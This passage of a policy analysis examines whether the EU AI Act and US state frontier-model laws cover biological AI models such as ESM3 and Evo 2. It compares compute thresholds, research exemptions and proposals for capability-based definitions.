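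Only an amendment would clearly help with small specialised models. A model that just predicts how influenza mutates cannot perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" under any reading the Commission might adopt. Even if an amendment removed that obstacle, Annex XIII would be poorly suited to assessing such a model, because four of its criteria concern parameters, compute, market impact and numbers of users, and a small academic model would score low on all of them.

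#### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models for scientific research and development, which could matter a great deal in a field where universities build most of the models. Hopkins thinks the exemption is narrow because it protects only models developed solely for research, and says that the commercially available ESM3-large falls outside it. But Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a study by the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service), that the exemption keeps models used for scientific research "largely outside" the Act's practical reach.

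The two views are compatible if Hopkins is right about commercial models and Ruiz Serra and colleagues are right about the rest. In Ruiz Serra and colleagues' data, academic institutions helped build 85% of biological models and companies helped build 38%, including some that both worked on. Extending the law to cover ESM3-large might therefore not change how the law treats most biological models.

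### What European researchers say about the rules

Ruiz Serra and colleagues examined 480 biological models, 383 of them from Epoch AI's database and the rest from reviews of the scientific literature. They conclude that the AI Act does not fully capture the risks specific to biology. They also find that the Act, the EU's rules on medical devices and the proposed Biotech Act all rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist for biological models.

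That finding is a serious problem for designation, because a regulator who wants to show that a protein model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models needs some way to compare them. Protein benchmarks are the best developed, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe how even these can mislead. Leading models may cluster near the maximum score, and some models were trained on close relatives of the test proteins. The same model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another that addresses a similar question.

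Other criteria in Annex XIII are easier to measure but could lead the Commission to focus on the wrong models. Ruiz Serra and colleagues report that the median company model was trained on 9 billion data points, about 650 times as many as the median academic model, which was trained on 13.9 million. If the Commission gave much weight to dataset size, it would look at company models first. That may be sensible for general capability, but the academic models include small ones trained specifically on pathogens.

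Most of the study is about whether models are ready for use in hospitals and industry, not whether they are dangerous. A model too unreliable for diagnosis may still help someone with harmful intentions. The short section on biosecurity cites research in which people got Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling those of human pathogens, even though its developers had left data on such viruses out of its training. The study takes this as a sign that controls on training data are necessary but not sufficient. The result is compatible with the finding that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how human viruses function, because a model can produce a similar sequence without being able to predict what it does. But it is a reason not to treat the absence of dangerous training data as proof that a model is safe.

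Ruiz Serra and colleagues also observe that companies' own safety policies can have the same gap as the law. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4b micro is a biology model trained on protein sequences for protein engineering. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI did not evaluate it under the framework it uses for its frontier models.

They recommend that the Commission consider an independent group of experts in AI, life sciences and regulation to advise on biosecurity and on how to assess these models. They also want the law to distinguish research tools from medical software and set separate requirements for each. These proposals would help a regulator evaluate models but would not by themselves bring any biological model within Article 51.

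GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has concentrated on the models the Act already covers. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes nine recommendations for providers of models with systemic risk. The paper finds that these providers have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the Commission's AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so officials struggle to compare results. Evaluations are also less consistent in covering "trusted access" programmes, which give selected users special access to a model. And the AI Office can see little of how companies respond when they discover a new biological risk.

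GovAI's priorities include reporting in a standard format how much a model helps people with biology, and stating in advance what a company will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. These changes would make the rules more useful for a large mixed-data model and help the Commission decide whether a smaller one is equivalent, because it would then have comparable results from the leading models. They would not help with ESM3 unless the Commission first accepted that it is general-purpose. In 2024, GovAI published an argument by John Halstead, one of the contributors to the new report, that specialised biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response.

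### American definitions

American laws on frontier models have fewer criteria and no equivalent of Annex XIII. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, compares them. New York and Illinois now match California's definition, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and so does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives. Apart from general-purpose status, the criteria in the comparison concern size, and none depends on whether a model was trained on a particular subject, such as biology or chemistry.

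New York's law originally also required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute, and it covered models distilled from larger ones. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. The cost requirement would have raised the effective threshold above 10^26 operations. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing has continued to get cheaper at the rate they reported, the same sum buys about 3 × 10^26 at the end of 2026. The law would therefore have covered fewer and fewer of the models just above 10^26, even without being amended. Removing the cost requirement broadened the law, but removing the distillation provision narrowed it, because a small model that gets its abilities from a large one is now outside the definition.

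The table shows how the combinations would treat three models. The mixed-data model is a slightly smaller version of the one Epoch AI imagined.

| Rule | Language model, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 14% proteins | Evo 2, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Small model of viral proteins, 3 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the 2025 guidelines | basic duties, and stricter ones if designated | probably not covered | not covered |
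| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | not covered | covered | not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Only the EU's rule covers the mixed-data model, though its basic duties are mainly to keep documentation and share information. The executive order was the only one that clearly covered Evo 2. None of them covers the small model, because each requires either a lot of compute or a wide range of abilities.

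A legislator could try to fill the gap by adding a criterion based on a model's intended use, such as biological design. The criterion would have no effect if the model also had to exceed 10^26 operations, since no biological model with a published compute figure comes near that. It would have to stand alone or come with a much lower compute threshold. Whether the law covered a model would then depend on how its developer described it, and a developer could describe a tool for designing viral proteins as a general research aid.

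#### A definition that moves

The Center for Data Innovation thinks a fixed amount of compute is the wrong basis for a definition. When the 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The think tank cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A category meant for a handful of models would then include hundreds, yet still exclude efficient or distilled models with similar abilities.

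It therefore wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. This is more specific than the "performance threshold" the think tank proposed in 2024, because it refers to the capabilities that could cause harm and names a body to choose them. If those capabilities included skill with viruses, the definition could cover a model trained on mixed data, regardless of how its developers had diluted the data. The definition would probably still exclude a specialised biological model, since the proposal concerns highly capable general-purpose models.

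Under the proposal, the definition should follow dangerous capabilities but also stay focused on a relatively small number of models, and these aims may conflict. If five models can give expert help with virology this year and 100 can do so in three years, the regulator must either let the category grow twentyfold or drop models that are as dangerous as the original five. The European definition of high-impact capabilities has the same difficulty because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model could fall outside that definition when better models are released, even though it is as dangerous as before.

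A moving definition can still make sense if the purpose is to study new capabilities when they first appear. By the time 100 models have the same ability, a regulator may understand it well and society may have better defences. But the argument depends on that understanding and those defences, and updating the definition on a schedule does not ensure either.

### Flexibility and certainty

With a fixed compute threshold, a company planning a language model knows before training whether the model will be presumed to pose systemic risk. But a company planning a commercial protein model with 10^24 FLOP has to guess whether the Commission will consider the model general, and then whether its capabilities are equivalent to those of models that do something entirely different. As Hopkins points out, the company may reasonably conclude that the law does not apply and leave out the safeguards.

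Discretion also takes time and staff. If a panel reviewed one model a week, it would need 23 years to get through the 1,196 in Epoch AI's latest count. It would have to choose which models to review, and would probably hear about the most famous ones first. Hopkins worries that case-by-case decisions would be inconsistent and that models nobody brought to the AI Office would escape review.

The Commission also may not be entirely neutral. It wants Europe to build more biological AI, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe the region as behind, with 69 models in Epoch AI's database against about 200 from the United States. Officials trying to attract developers may hesitate to single one out. A threshold avoids that problem because it applies to every developer who crosses it.

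However, a precise rule is easier to avoid. If the limit is 50% biological data, a developer can aim for 49%, a change that would make little difference under an overall assessment. Discretion also lets a regulator respond to something legislators did not foresee, such as a language model that becomes dangerous only when it can run other software. The editors of the study by Erben and colleagues made a similar point about the whole system for classifying general-purpose models, writing that science had not reached a clear consensus and that the issues required some flexibility.

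The numbers in these laws can change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when technology makes this necessary, and California's law requires an annual reassessment.

The Commission could make its decisions more predictable by saying in advance how it will use its discretion. Hopkins recommends guidance on what counts as generality in biology, so that developers would not have to wait for decisions about individual models. The guidelines already give chess and weather models as examples of what the law leaves out. If they added a few examples of biological models that are covered and a few that are not, developers of large protein and DNA models would know whether the law covers theirs. The examples would matter much less for a small model trained on a single family of viruses, which would remain outside the Act on any reading of "general-purpose".
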